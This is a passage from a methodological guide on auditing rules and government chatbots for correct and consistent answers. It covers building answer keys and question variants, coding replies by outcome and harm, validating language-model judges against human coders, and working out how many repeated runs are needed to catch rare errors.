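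The developers also keep a frozen copy of the index for testing, according to the documentation for *govuk-chat*. This lets them try a new model while the documents stay the same. A separate test copy receives the live index every night, as *Populating OpenSearch* explains, so an edit could change the answer to a test question the next day. The public can't use either copy. The Government Digital Service judges changes to the chatbot partly on "consistent performance and answers", but its published results don't include a figure for this.

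New York City disclosed much less. The NYC Comptroller's auditors suspected that updates to the data made its chatbot's answers vary. If so, the 311 content that the city added in March 2025 is a plausible cause, because the new pages could have displaced business guidance, as in the cash example.

Retrieval might also explain why "NYC" and "nyc" led to different replies. Microsoft advises developers to clean up questions the same way as the stored passages before computing embeddings. For example, a program that converts the passages to lowercase should convert the questions too. If the city's chatbot kept capital letters, the two spellings could have had different embeddings and retrieved different passages. But the auditors didn't publish the passages behind each reply or the dates of the updates, so outsiders can't check either explanation.

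## Choosing the test questions and collecting the answers

Outside testers usually can't see a chatbot's model, system prompt or search index, but they can decide what to ask and how. Before they start asking, they should choose the questions, prepare variants of them and write down the correct answers. If they write the answers after reading the chatbot's replies, a fluent reply may influence what they count as correct.

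### Choosing the questions

The best questions are ones that people really ask. An operator can draw a random sample from the chatbot's logs, remove personal details, and add questions from complaints and from staff who answer the phones. Outsiders can use public forums, press reports or readers' letters. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and online manipulation, audited chatbots' answers about US elections in June 2026. It consulted current and former election officials to make sure its questions were ones that voters really have (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026).

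A random sample shows what typical users experience, but it will contain few of the rare questions on which a wrong answer does the most harm. The tester should therefore add a hand-picked set. These examples would suit a New York City chatbot:

| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Common rule | "Can my shop refuse cash?" |
| Exception, asked directly | "Can I refuse cash if I have a cash-to-card machine?" |
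| Exception, within a broader question | "I'm opening a shop. Which kinds of payment do I have to accept?" |
| Recent rule change | "Can my shop in Albany refuse cash?" |
| High harm | "Can I lock out a tenant who owes me rent?" |
| Should decline | "Will I win if I sue my landlord?" |

Exceptions appear twice in the test questions because a direct question makes the chatbot more likely to mention them. Utah asks voters to write four identification digits on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. Of 36 replies to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. A test with only direct questions would have missed this weakness.

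The tester should report the two sets separately, because hand-picked hard questions will make the chatbot look worse than it is for most users. Both sets need questions whose correct answers vary, as the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers showed. Keeping some questions private also helps, because it stops the operator from fixing only the answers being tested.

### Writing the answer key

The answer key gives the correct answer to each question, the rule that supports it and the date somebody checked it. The answers should come from the law, contract or official policy itself. If the chatbot takes its answer from an outdated help page and the tester copies the key from the same page, the wrong answer will count as right.

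De la Fuente and colleagues wrote full answers, including deadlines, exceptions and possible changes to the law, before scoring any replies. This let them catch mistakes that sounded plausible. In Arizona's 2026 elections, for example, voters have five calendar days after Election Day to resolve a mismatched signature. Five of the six models gave the older limit of five business days. The new limit covers only the 2024–2026 election cycles, so an answer key should also record when a rule expires.

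If an organization's own sources contradict each other, as Cursor's did about using two computers, the tester should ask for a written ruling or leave the question out.

### A complete entry

The ruling in Moffatt's case quotes the chatbot's reply but not Moffatt's question, so nobody can repeat its exact wording. The entry below uses a new question about the same rule, which still appears in Air Canada's *Bereavement travel*. The outcome code is a short label for what an answer tells the person to do.

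| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | "Last week I flew to my grandmother's funeral and back at full price. Can I still get Air Canada's bereavement fare?" |
| Outcome code | Forbidden |
| Must include | Customers can't claim the fare after completing their travel |
| Must not include | Any offer to accept a later claim, such as within 90 days of the ticket date |
| Useful but not required | For a future trip, request the fare by phone |
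| Rule | Bereavement policy, exclusion of requests after travel |
| Checked | 5 December 2026; the page has no date |
| Check again | Before each round of tests |
| Reason for including it | A wrong answer cost Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars |

Without the words "and back", two different answers might both be defensible, because the web page doesn't make clear whether a customer halfway through a trip can still get the fare for the flight home. Moffatt first applied at that stage, after the outward flight but a day before the return flight, which was on a separate ticket.

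The tester should also check the airline's tariff, the contract on which the web page is based. Air Canada relied on its tariff in Moffatt's case but never gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal the relevant text, so the ruling doesn't settle what the tariff contains.

### Writing variants

Some variants should keep the question's meaning and right answer, while others should change one important fact so that the right answer changes. One of the variants below falls under a different policy, Air Canada's *Refund and Exchange Policy in Case of Death*, which allows refunds when an immediate relative dies after the customer has bought a ticket to visit them.

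| Variant | What differs | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I flew to my gran's funeral and back last week and paid full fare. Is it too late for the bereavement rate?" | Wording | Same |
| "flew to my grandmothers funeral and back last week full price can i still get the bereavment fare" | Spelling | Same |
| The original question in French | Language | Same |
| "I'm a retired teacher. Last week I flew to…" | Irrelevant personal detail | Same |
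| "My grandmother died yesterday. Can I get the bereavement fare if I fly on Friday?" | Hasn't traveled yet | Yes, by phone, if the fare type qualifies |
| "My cousin died yesterday. Can I get the bereavement fare if I fly on Friday?" | Relative not covered | No |
| "I got the bereavement fare by phone and flew home yesterday. Can I still send the death certificate?" | Sending documents, not claiming | Yes, within 7 days of returning |
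| "My grandmother died before the trip I'd booked to visit her. Can I get my money back?" | Different policy | Yes, a refund |

The first variant shows why the key needs an outcome code and not just "yes" or "no". The correct reply to the variant begins "Yes, it's too late" and the correct answer to the original question is "no", but both tell the customer the same thing.

Without variants that should change the answer, a chatbot that refuses every bereavement request would get a perfect score. A second person should check that the other variants keep the original meaning. For translations, that person should be fluent in the language and use the organization's own terms.

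### Keeping repeats and variants apart

A tester should ask each wording several times, unchanged, and record those runs separately from the runs of other wordings. Otherwise, two quite different faults can look the same. Suppose a tester asks two chatbots the cash question in two wordings, ten times each:

| Chatbot | First wording | Second wording | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to wording | 10 "no" | 10 "yes" | 10 "no", 10 "yes" |
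| Inconsistent from run to run | 5 "no", 5 "yes" | 5 "no", 5 "yes" | 10 "no", 10 "yes" |

The last column is the same for both chatbots, but their faults need different repairs. The first chatbot's search might retrieve the wrong passage for the second wording, while the second chatbot's answers vary when either wording is repeated. Asking each wording only once, as New York's auditors may have done with their summer camp question, would not distinguish the two faults either.

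### Who is asking

To tell whether a chatbot's answers depend on who is asking, a tester must also measure how much they vary when the same person repeats the same question. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in a test of 25 models. The researchers asked each model for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as housing costs or gun control. They repeated these requests for 100 invented Americans, each described with details such as age, sex and occupation. As a control, they also asked each model one question about genetically modified food 100 times for the same person.

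A program compared how similar the answers were in meaning. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people were less alike than repeated answers to one person. When the researchers instead compared the names of organizations and other entities in the answers, this was true of only 14 models, about what chance would produce. The repeated answers covered only one person and one topic, so they are a weak baseline for the other 14 topics.

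The similarity score also can't show whether a difference matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave people under 21 simpler explanations of border security, comparing border documents to a library card. Such simplification lowers the score even if the facts are the same. Refusals are a more serious difference. Claude 3.5 declined to provide facts 58 times, mainly when the person was a child.

People don't normally give a rules chatbot a full description of themselves, but they do volunteer details like "I'm 19" or "I'm a pensioner". The tester can add one such detail to a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on it, then compare the answers with those from repeats of the plain question.

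### English and Spanish

The ISD audit asked six models the same questions in English and Spanish. It used 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, which produced 900 ordinary answers per language. The English answers were accurate and complete 71 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the Spanish ones. Every model did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89 to 82 percent, and Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61 to 38 percent.

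Nearly two-thirds of the drop came from incomplete, ambiguous or hedged answers. Spanish speakers often got the correct core information without a deadline or exception they needed. The share of outdated or wrong answers rose from 12 to 18 percent. The gap almost disappeared when the questions contained false or misleading claims about elections. The models refuted those claims 91 percent of the time in English and 89 percent in Spanish. A tester who translated only one kind of question could therefore find a large gap or almost none, depending on the kind chosen.

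De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt only once. With 900 answers in each language, run-to-run inconsistency is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 percentage points, but it could easily explain why one model answered one question correctly in English and wrongly in Spanish. A tester who finds such a pair should repeat both versions before attributing the difference to language.

### Ready-made questions: CitizenQuery-UK

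Testers can save time by using a ready-made set of questions and answers. The largest for government guidance is CitizenQuery-UK, described in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). It contains 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on subjects from benefits to childcare, based on 2,781 GOV.UK pages. A language model, Qwen 2.5, wrote the questions and expected answers for people of different ages, incomes and regions, imitating the style of online forum posts. The researchers also published a program that builds a similar set from another government's website.

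They tested 11 models, seven of them on 7,355 questions and four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500. A program split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the expected answer. Suppose a reply makes eight claims, and the expected answer contains five facts and supports four of the claims. The share of claims supported is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5, and the ratio of supported claims to expected facts is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The score, which is 1 for a perfect reply, combines these as 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8), or 0.62.

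| Measure | Result across the 11 models |
|---|---|
| Average score | 0.75 (Kimi K2) to 0.87 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Median score | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Questions declined | 0 to 1.4% |
| Claims beyond the number in the expected answer | 5 to 17 per reply |

The median, or middle score, was above the average for every model, so most replies scored well while a minority scored very badly. Shorter replies didn't generally score better. Six models gave shorter replies after seeing three example answers, and five of them scored lower than before.

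The standard deviation here measures how widely scores vary from one question to another. The published results contain no repeated runs, and a model that gave the same reply every time could produce the same spread of scores. The Open Data Institute (ODI) in London, where some of the researchers work, describes the models in its summary as "inconsistent and hard to rely upon". That could suggest that the models change their answers, but the published results don't test whether they do.

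The low refusal rate is also hard to interpret. Every question came from a page that should answer it, so the set doesn't test whether models decline questions they ought to decline. But the models answered from memory, without searching GOV.UK, and where they got the facts wrong, declining would have been better. A chatbot that searches official guidance might perform quite differently.

Synthetic questions have other limits. The method produced about nine questions per page, so an obscure page counts as much as a popular one. A question written from a page tends to fit that page, whereas real users leave out facts, start from mistaken assumptions or ask about two rules at once. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, less than half a percent of the set. Majithia and colleagues also acknowledge that the expected answers go out of date as GOV.UK changes.

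The automatic scoring may be lenient too. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about 17 more claims per reply than the expected answers, which average about 500 characters. For its average score to be accurate, those short answers would have to support at least 77 percent of its claims. Either many claims repeated the same facts, or the small model that judged them accepted claims that the expected answers didn't contain.

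CitizenQuery-UK can help operators compare models before choosing one and come up with test questions. Anyone who borrows its questions should check each expected answer against the current rule.

### Collecting the answers

If the chatbot works without an account, the simplest way to start each run in a fresh session is to log out and open a new private browser window. If it requires an account, the tester should create a new one and turn off memory and personalization. Logged-out users may reach a different model, though, so the test should match how most people use the service.

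Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini using new accounts with identical settings and a clean browser profile, and opened a new chat for every question. When they compared two routes to a model, they sent the prompts within seconds of each other so that an update was unlikely to affect only one route. They asked at most 150 questions every three hours. They used a program to operate the chat pages, which some providers' terms forbid, so a tester may need the operator's permission or have to type the questions by hand.

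Both the rule and the chatbot's reply can depend on location. The question should name the city or state unless the test is meant to show which location the chatbot assumes. The ISD researchers also made their requests appear to come from the state they were asking about. All repeats of one question should use the same location, device and language.

Asking the whole list in repeated rounds is better than asking one question ten times in a row. If the operator changes something halfway through, every question will have answers from before and after the change. Spreading the rounds over different hours also covers busy and quiet periods, and makes it less likely that every reply comes from a cache.

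For each run, the tester should save:

- the exact question and the full reply, including links
- the date, time and time zone
- the location, language and access mode, which is the route used to collect the answer, such as a chat page, an app or an API
- whether the tester was logged in, and any model name on the screen
- a screenshot of the whole exchange

Screenshots matter because copied text can be incomplete. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that the copy button in one version of ChatGPT left out a short introduction that users could see. Moffatt's screenshot also preserved the chatbot's words for the tribunal, whereas no evidence showed whether an airline employee had mentioned the rule on the phone.

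Testers should also record refusals and error messages. They may retry after a technical error but should keep the failed attempt, because failures can cluster around particular topics. In the ConsistencyAI test, about 70 percent of the errors that remained after repeated attempts came from one topic, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

### Why API answers may not match the public page

Collecting answers through an API is faster than typing into a web page, but an API for the underlying model doesn't include a city's system prompt, document search or filters. Even for general chatbots like ChatGPT, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the chat page, across seven combinations of model and settings and nine sets of questions.

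Answers were also more stable through the API than on the chat pages. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9 percent of the time through the API and 94.8 percent of the time on the chat pages. The difference was largest for GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 5.6 percentage points, and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.7.

Hidden instructions may explain part of the difference between the chat pages and the API. When the researchers added publicly circulated copies of the chat pages' system prompts to their API requests, agreement between runs fell almost to the chat pages' level, but the accuracy gap hardly changed. They also couldn't confirm that the chat pages and the API used exactly the same version of each model.

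A health study from September 2026 better shows what such differences mean for someone seeking advice. Pu and colleagues sent 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each through the API and on the ChatGPT page. They checked whether answers differed more between the two routes than between repeats on the same route.

| What they compared | Same route | Different routes |
|---|---|---|
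| Web pages cited (GPT-5.4) | 17.5% overlap | 10.9% overlap |
| Medical conditions, tests and treatments (GPT-5.4) | 61.9% | 58.6% |
| Levels of care, such as self-care or emergency care (GPT-5.4) | 74.0% | 71.4% |

The level of care is the closest match here to the outcome of a rules question, and its small difference between the chat page and the API could be due to chance. The form of the answers changed more. GPT-5.3 wrote about 377 words on the chat page, compared with 268 through the API, and asked the patient for further details more often on the chat page. GPT-5.4 asked for details more often through the API. A tester therefore can't assume that the difference measured for one model will apply to the next.

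The page may also have features that the API lacks. ChatGPT's health mode didn't switch on for eight of the 50 questions, all of them about someone other than the user. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT provided registration deadlines and other voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, across languages. The ISD audit had tested five of its six models by API in June, so its figures may not match what ChatGPT users saw before the November election.

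A tester who needs the speed of an API can put a sample of the questions to both the API and the public page, asking each question more than once on each. If the API's answers differ from the page's no more than the page's own answers differ from each other, the API is a reasonable substitute for the page until that chatbot's model or settings change. If they differ more, the tester should use the public page for any figure about what users are told.

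## Scoring the answers

A tester who asks 50 questions ten times each ends up with 500 saved replies, few of them worded alike. The tester first needs to reduce each reply to what it tells the person to do. The tester can then score whether each answer is correct, how often answers to the same question agree, and how much harm a faulty answer could do. Combining the scores would hide which of the three was poor.

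### From replies to outcome codes

Suppose a rail company refunds unused tickets if the customer applies within 30 days of buying them. A tester asks the company's chatbot five times, "I bought a ticket 20 days ago and haven't used it. Can I get my money back?"

| Run | Reply | Outcome code | Correctness | Effect on a customer who believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Yes. Apply within 30 days of purchase." | Allowed, 30 days | Correct | Gets the refund |
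| 2 | "Yes. You have 90 days from purchase to apply." | Allowed, 90 days | Wrong | Loses the refund by waiting more than ten days |
| 3 | "Yes, we refund unused tickets." | Allowed, no deadline | Incomplete | May lose the refund by waiting |
| 4 | "No, we don't refund tickets." | Forbidden | Wrong | Gives up the refund |
| 5 | "Sorry, I can't help with refunds." | No answer | No answer | Has to ask elsewhere |

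This chatbot's stability score depends on how much detail the codes include. If they included only "allowed", "forbidden" or "no answer", the first three replies would match and stability would be 60 percent. With the deadline included, no two replies match and stability is 20 percent. The detailed codes are better here, because a customer who believes the limit is 90 days may wait too long. But a separate code for every mention of a form or phone number would count harmless variation as instability. A sensible rule is to code whatever the answer key lists under "must include" or "must not include".

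The tester should draft the codes before reading any replies and include an "other" code for unexpected ones, such as a reply that answers both "yes" and "no". If the same kind of unexpected reply keeps appearing, the tester should give it its own code and recode the earlier replies.

A tester can score a single reply for correctness but needs several replies to the same question to measure agreement. Besides the share of replies that give the most common answer, the tester can report the share of pairs of replies that match. If seven of ten replies are "allowed, 30 days" and three are "forbidden", stability by the first measure is 70 percent. The ten replies make 45 pairs, of which 21 match on "allowed, 30 days" and 3 on "forbidden", so pair agreement is 24 ÷ 45, or 53 percent. Pair agreement estimates how likely two customers who ask the same question are to get the same answer.

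### Correct, incomplete and out of date

An answer can be free of errors and still leave out what the person needs. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of voters' questions, found factual errors in 6.9 percent of Google's AI search summaries and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's replies in autumn 2025. It found none in early 2026, but in that second round ChatGPT listed the candidates incompletely in 88.9 percent of its replies about who was running for governor.

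The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because at least 79 of the 402 replies in the second round were bare lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. Google began to answer many election searches this way partway through that round. A tester should give these lists their own outcome code and leave them out of the count of correct answers.

De la Fuente and colleagues used a scale for voting questions that other testers could adapt:

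| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Current, correct and complete for the question |
| Incomplete | The core answer is correct, but a voter who follows it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected |
| Outdated | Presents an old date or rule as current |
| Inaccurate | Contradicts the answer key, invents a requirement, or states a conditional outcome as certain |
| Declined | Gives no answer |

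Separating outdated answers from other errors is useful because they suggest a different repair, such as removing an old page.

The scale is less good at measuring harm. In English, 16 percent of the answers were incomplete, 6 percent outdated and 6 percent inaccurate. The researchers added the last two figures and reported that 12 percent of answers could meaningfully mislead voters. But some of the inaccurate answers were right about the question and wrong only on a side issue. An incomplete answer, by the scale's definition, could cause someone to lose their vote, so the true share of harmful answers could be higher or lower than 12 percent.

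### How serious an error is

A larger voting study in autumn 2026 scored harm separately. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it from Dewey Digital. The study's second interim report, *AI Midterms Part 2*, covers 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms, according to its announcement, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

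Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the October results that the broadcaster NPR reported for questions about how to vote. Of the answers, 13.9 percent were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 percent, or about two in five of the faulty answers, the mistake was serious enough that a voter who trusted the answer might miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or leave out a necessary step. The 12 percent from de la Fuente and colleagues counts every outdated or inaccurate answer, so it is more comparable to the 13.9 percent than to the 5.9 percent.

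Results varied widely between platforms, which the average does not show. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used an API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. One of Claude's answers gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Voters who believe those dates may lose the chance to vote, whereas a deadline that was too early would probably just make them hurry. In the refund example, "90 days" is a more serious error than "25 days".

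Four levels are enough for the refund question:

- **0, no harm:** the customer gets the refund (run 1)
- **1, inconvenience:** the customer has to hurry or ask elsewhere (run 5)
- **2, possible loss:** the customer loses money by waiting (runs 2 and 3)
- **3, likely loss:** the customer loses money by doing what the answer implies (run 4)

Run 3 contains no false statement, but it gets the same level as run 2 because a customer could lose the refund in the same way. The levels also distinguish between equally stable chatbots. If a chatbot alternates between the answers in runs 1 and 4, half its customers lose a refund, whereas alternating between runs 1 and 5 is a nuisance.

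### Deciding whether two answers agree

People can assign the outcome codes by hand, but reading 500 replies takes a long time. Software can assign the codes or compare the replies directly. The methods differ in how they treat two replies that are identical except for "30 days" in one and "90 days" in the other.

| Method | How it works | "30 days" and "90 days" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
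| Human coders | People read each reply and assign a code | Different | Slow, and coders sometimes disagree |
| Word overlap | A program counts shared words | Nearly identical | Ignores meaning |
| Embedding similarity | A program compares lists of numbers that represent meaning | Often nearly identical | One changed number or "not" may barely affect the score |
| Entailment | A model estimates whether each reply implies the other | Different, if checked both ways | Harmless extra detail can count as disagreement |
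| Model as judge | A language model reads the replies and gives a verdict | Usually different | Can make the same mistake every time |

A tester who compares answers by word overlap can accept a contradiction and reject a paraphrase. For example, "You can claim a refund within 30 days of purchase" shares nine of its ten words with the same sentence changed to "90 days", which contradicts it. It shares only the word "days" with "Money back is available for thirty days after buying", which states the same rule.

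Embeddings handle paraphrases better but have trouble with numbers. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, notes that "155" and "156" lie very close together as embeddings, and had to set a strict cutoff to tell them apart. A cutoff that strict may also separate two sentences that mean the same thing. Shergadwala reduced this problem by having a program extract the number first. For deadlines, fees and ages, a tester can compare the extracted numbers directly, if the program also recognizes numbers written as words, such as "thirty days".

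One reply entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. This has to be checked in both directions. "You can claim within 30 days" implies "You can get a refund", but the second doesn't imply any particular deadline, so the two replies differ in detail. The 90-day reply in a sense implies the 30-day one, because a company that accepts claims until day 90 also accepts them on day 30. The conflict appears only in the reverse check, since the 30-day reply doesn't imply the 90-day one.

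### Consistency on security questions

*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used entailment to measure consistency. The researchers took 270 requests for security and privacy advice from real chatbot conversations and put each to five models, ten times per model. Three judging models scored every reply against a checklist and picked out the sentences that addressed each item. An entailment model then compared those sentences for all 45 pairs of runs. The researchers counted a question as consistently answered if its average score exceeded 0.5.

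| Model | Questions answered consistently | Average quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

Llama 4 was the most consistent model but gave the worst advice, so a buyer who looked only at consistency would have chosen it.

These percentages can include questions to which a model gave contradictory answers. In the earlier example, seven replies allowed a refund and three refused it. If the entailment model scored every matching pair 1 and every contradictory pair 0, the average would be 0.53, and the question would count as consistently answered even though three customers in ten were told the opposite of the rest. Real scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and differences in detail also lower them, so the percentages could overstate or understate consistency.

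The researchers also found contradictions between replies that had both scored at least 9 out of 10. Someone asked whether a website is safe because it uses HTTPS, the secure connection that browsers mark with a padlock. One Claude reply listed two guarantees, encryption and a check on the site's domain name, but another stated that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both replies stated that HTTPS doesn't make a site safe, so a tester using outcome codes would probably count them as the same answer.

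Another pair of answers did not contradict each other but could do more harm. Two Gemini replies recommended the same default permissions for files on a Linux computer, but only one added stricter settings for private data. A person who received the other reply might leave private files readable by other users of the machine. A chatbot that explains rules could cause similar harm by leaving out an exception.

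Entailment was still a reasonable choice for this study, because it matched the researchers' own judgment of 50 pairs of replies better than two similarity measures did. For a rules chatbot, though, outcome codes measure more directly what the tester wants to know.

### Language models as judges

A judging model can assign outcome codes quickly if the tester gives it the question, the reply, the answer key and a definition of each code. Its codes may look dependable because they hardly change when it scores the same reply again. Shergadwala, of the software company Workday, tested whether the reasons behind such verdicts are equally stable.

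The test used two invented workplace tools, one that wrote performance reviews and one that wrote career statements. Four kinds of judge answered yes-or-no questions about the tools' output, such as whether a text had no more than 200 words, and gave a reason each time. Across repeated runs, the verdicts agreed more than 99 percent of the time, but the reasons often differed. To measure how consistent the reasons were, Shergadwala grouped matching ones and divided the size of the largest group by the number of runs.

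| What the judge had to do | Runs that gave the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Count something, such as words | As low as 19% |
| Judge tone or style | 35–83% |
| Find a specific item in the text | Over 90% |

On the worst counting question, only about one run in five gave the most common reason, largely because the judges reported different numbers. The verdict can stay the same if the text is well under the limit, since 155 and 156 words both pass. With a text of 199 words, such errors could change the verdict.

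A judge's reasons can vary harmlessly, since two different phrases can both show that a review has a constructive tone, but the variation can also reveal that the judge is using the wrong test. For example, a judge might mark a refund reply as correct in every run, sometimes because the deadline matches the answer key and sometimes because the reply is clear and helpful. If being clear and helpful is enough, the judge would also pass a reply with the wrong deadline, such as "You have 90 days". Testers should read some of the reasons as well as the verdicts. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything that code can check and leaving only questions of meaning to a model.

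A model used as a judge can also score its own replies too high. In the security study, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own replies the highest average score. GPT-5.5 scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini, while Claude scored GPT-5.5 0.07 points above Gemini, and Gemini scored itself 0.07 points above GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may have been the best, since Claude also ranked it first, but its own scores exaggerated the lead. Kim and colleagues averaged the three judges' scores to reduce the bias. A tester with only one judge would do better to choose a model from a different company than the chatbot's.

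However, averaging can hide disagreement between scorers. When users asked for ways around a platform's restrictions, GPT-5.5 marked Llama 4's replies as breaking the checklist's ethical rules in five of ten runs, Gemini in three and Claude in one. Such a spread usually means that the scoring instructions are too vague, and a person should clarify them.

### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on a judge, the tester should have two people code a sample of replies independently, without seeing the judge's codes. Human coders can disagree too. In one part of Kim and colleagues' study, two security researchers initially agreed on only 83 percent of cases when deciding which user messages concerned security or privacy, and they settled the rest by discussion. If coders can't agree on what counts as "incomplete", the definition needs work, because it doesn't give the judge a clear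 standard.

The tester can then compare the judge's codes with the ones that the people agreed on. In this invented example, both have scored 100 answers:

| | Judge says "right" | Judge says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| People say "right" | 93 | 3 |
| People say "wrong" | 3 | 1 |

The judge agreed with the people on 94 of the 100 answers, but it flagged only one of the four answers the people marked wrong.

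Researchers often adjust agreement for chance, since two coders who label almost everything "right" will agree most of the time without reading carefully. Both of the common measures use the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and Gwet's AC1 estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa assumes that each coder assigns labels at random in their usual proportions. Here both coders say "right" 96 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.923, and kappa is only 0.22. AC1 assumes that coders guess only when they are uncertain. Its chance agreement is 2 × 0.96 × 0.04, or 0.077, so AC1 is 0.94.

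Shergadwala prefers AC1 because kappa can fall sharply when nearly all the verdicts are the same, even if the coders almost always agree. AC1 suits a study of whether a judge gives consistent verdicts. In a chatbot test, though, a low kappa is a useful sign that the judge and the people rarely agree on which answers are wrong. Publishing the four counts with either score is safest.

Rare errors also make a small random check unreliable. De la Fuente and colleagues used a model to code replies to 600 leading questions about disputed election claims, and analysts reviewed 5 percent (about 30) of the replies. They put the model's accuracy at 92 to 100 percent. But the model had coded only 11 of the 600 replies as supporting a false claim, so a random sample of 30 would most likely contain at most one of these. To test a judge on the answers that matter most, people should check every reply it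 marks as wrong and a random sample of those it marks as right.

For the ordinary voting questions, a model first listed possible errors in each reply, and seven analysts then assigned the codes. Starting with a list saves time and can catch errors that people miss. But analysts who see the list may look less hard for errors that aren't on it, so people who haven't seen it should code at least part of the sample.

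### Which answers to count

Even if every answer is coded correctly, the published percentage depends on what the tester divides by. New York City's technology office said its MyCity chatbot was consistently over 95 percent accurate. The NYC Comptroller's auditors found that the office had divided by the number of prompts "recorded" rather than the number of questions people had asked. With all questions counted, the rates for August 2025 ranged from 84.8 to 92.7 percent. The office's accuracy rate also left out replies it had labeled "Room for Improvement".

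A hypothetical example shows how much such choices can change the result. In one week, people ask 200 questions, and the system records 180 replies. Reviewers mark 160 of these replies as accurate, 12 as having room for improvement and 8 as wrong.

| Accurate replies divided by | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replies marked accurate or wrong | 160 ÷ 168 | 95% |
| All recorded replies | 160 ÷ 180 | 89% |
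| All questions asked | 160 ÷ 200 | 80% |

The last figure, 80 percent, best reflects what users experienced if the 20 unrecorded questions got no reply. If the system failed to save some replies, a few of those people may have received correct answers, in which case 80 percent is too low. A tester can avoid having to choose one figure by publishing all the counts, along with separate figures for how many questions got an answer and how many of those answers were correct.

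Leaving out refusals would have made MyCity's chatbot look much more useful than it was. One of the office's weekly reports covered 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had failed to answer 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was.

The office and the auditors also disagreed about user feedback. The auditors reported that 50 of the 70 ratings in July and August 2025, or 71 percent, were negative. The office said that negative feedback came to about 2.25 percent of all responses, which is roughly 50 out of the 2,200 or so questions people had asked.

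The auditors rightly objected that the office's figure counts everyone who didn't click as satisfied. But their own figure covers only about 3 percent of the questions, and annoyed users may be more likely to click. If each respondent rated one answer, the share of answers that displeased users could be anywhere from 2 percent, if everyone who didn't click was satisfied, to 99 percent, if none of them were. Ratings also don't measure accuracy, because a restaurant owner who is pleased to be told, wrongly, that the business can go cash-free has no reason to press "thumbs down".

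## How many times to ask each question

If a chatbot gives a wrong answer to one customer in twenty, a test that asks the question ten times will probably miss it. The number of times the question is asked determines which errors the test is likely to find, so the tester should choose that number before collecting any answers.

### The chance of seeing a rare answer

Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer to the cash question with probability p, and each run is independent of the others. One run avoids the wrong answer with probability 1 − p, and n runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the wrong answer at least once is therefore:

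1 − (1 − p)^n

If a chatbot gives a wrong answer to a question 5 percent of the time, the chance that it never does so in ten runs is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Asking ten times therefore reveals the error only about 40 percent of the time.

| How often the chatbot is wrong | Seen within 5 runs | Seen within 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |
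| 20% | 67% | 89% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 299 |

If a chatbot gives each of two answers half the time, asking the question five times will usually reveal both. To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare error at least once, a tester needs to ask about 3/p times, where p is the fraction of answers that contain the error.

Rare errors can also mislead a tester about which questions have a problem. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5 percent of the time on each of 50 questions, and a tester asks each one ten times. The tester will see about 25 wrong answers, spread over about 20 questions. The other 30 or so will show no errors even though they are just as error-prone, and a repair aimed at the 20 would miss them.

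The formula fails if the runs aren't independent, as when a cache returns one stored reply every time.

### What a string of identical answers rules out

The same arithmetic works in reverse. If n runs produce no wrong answers, the tester can ask how high the error rate could be and still leave a 5 percent chance of such a clean result. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

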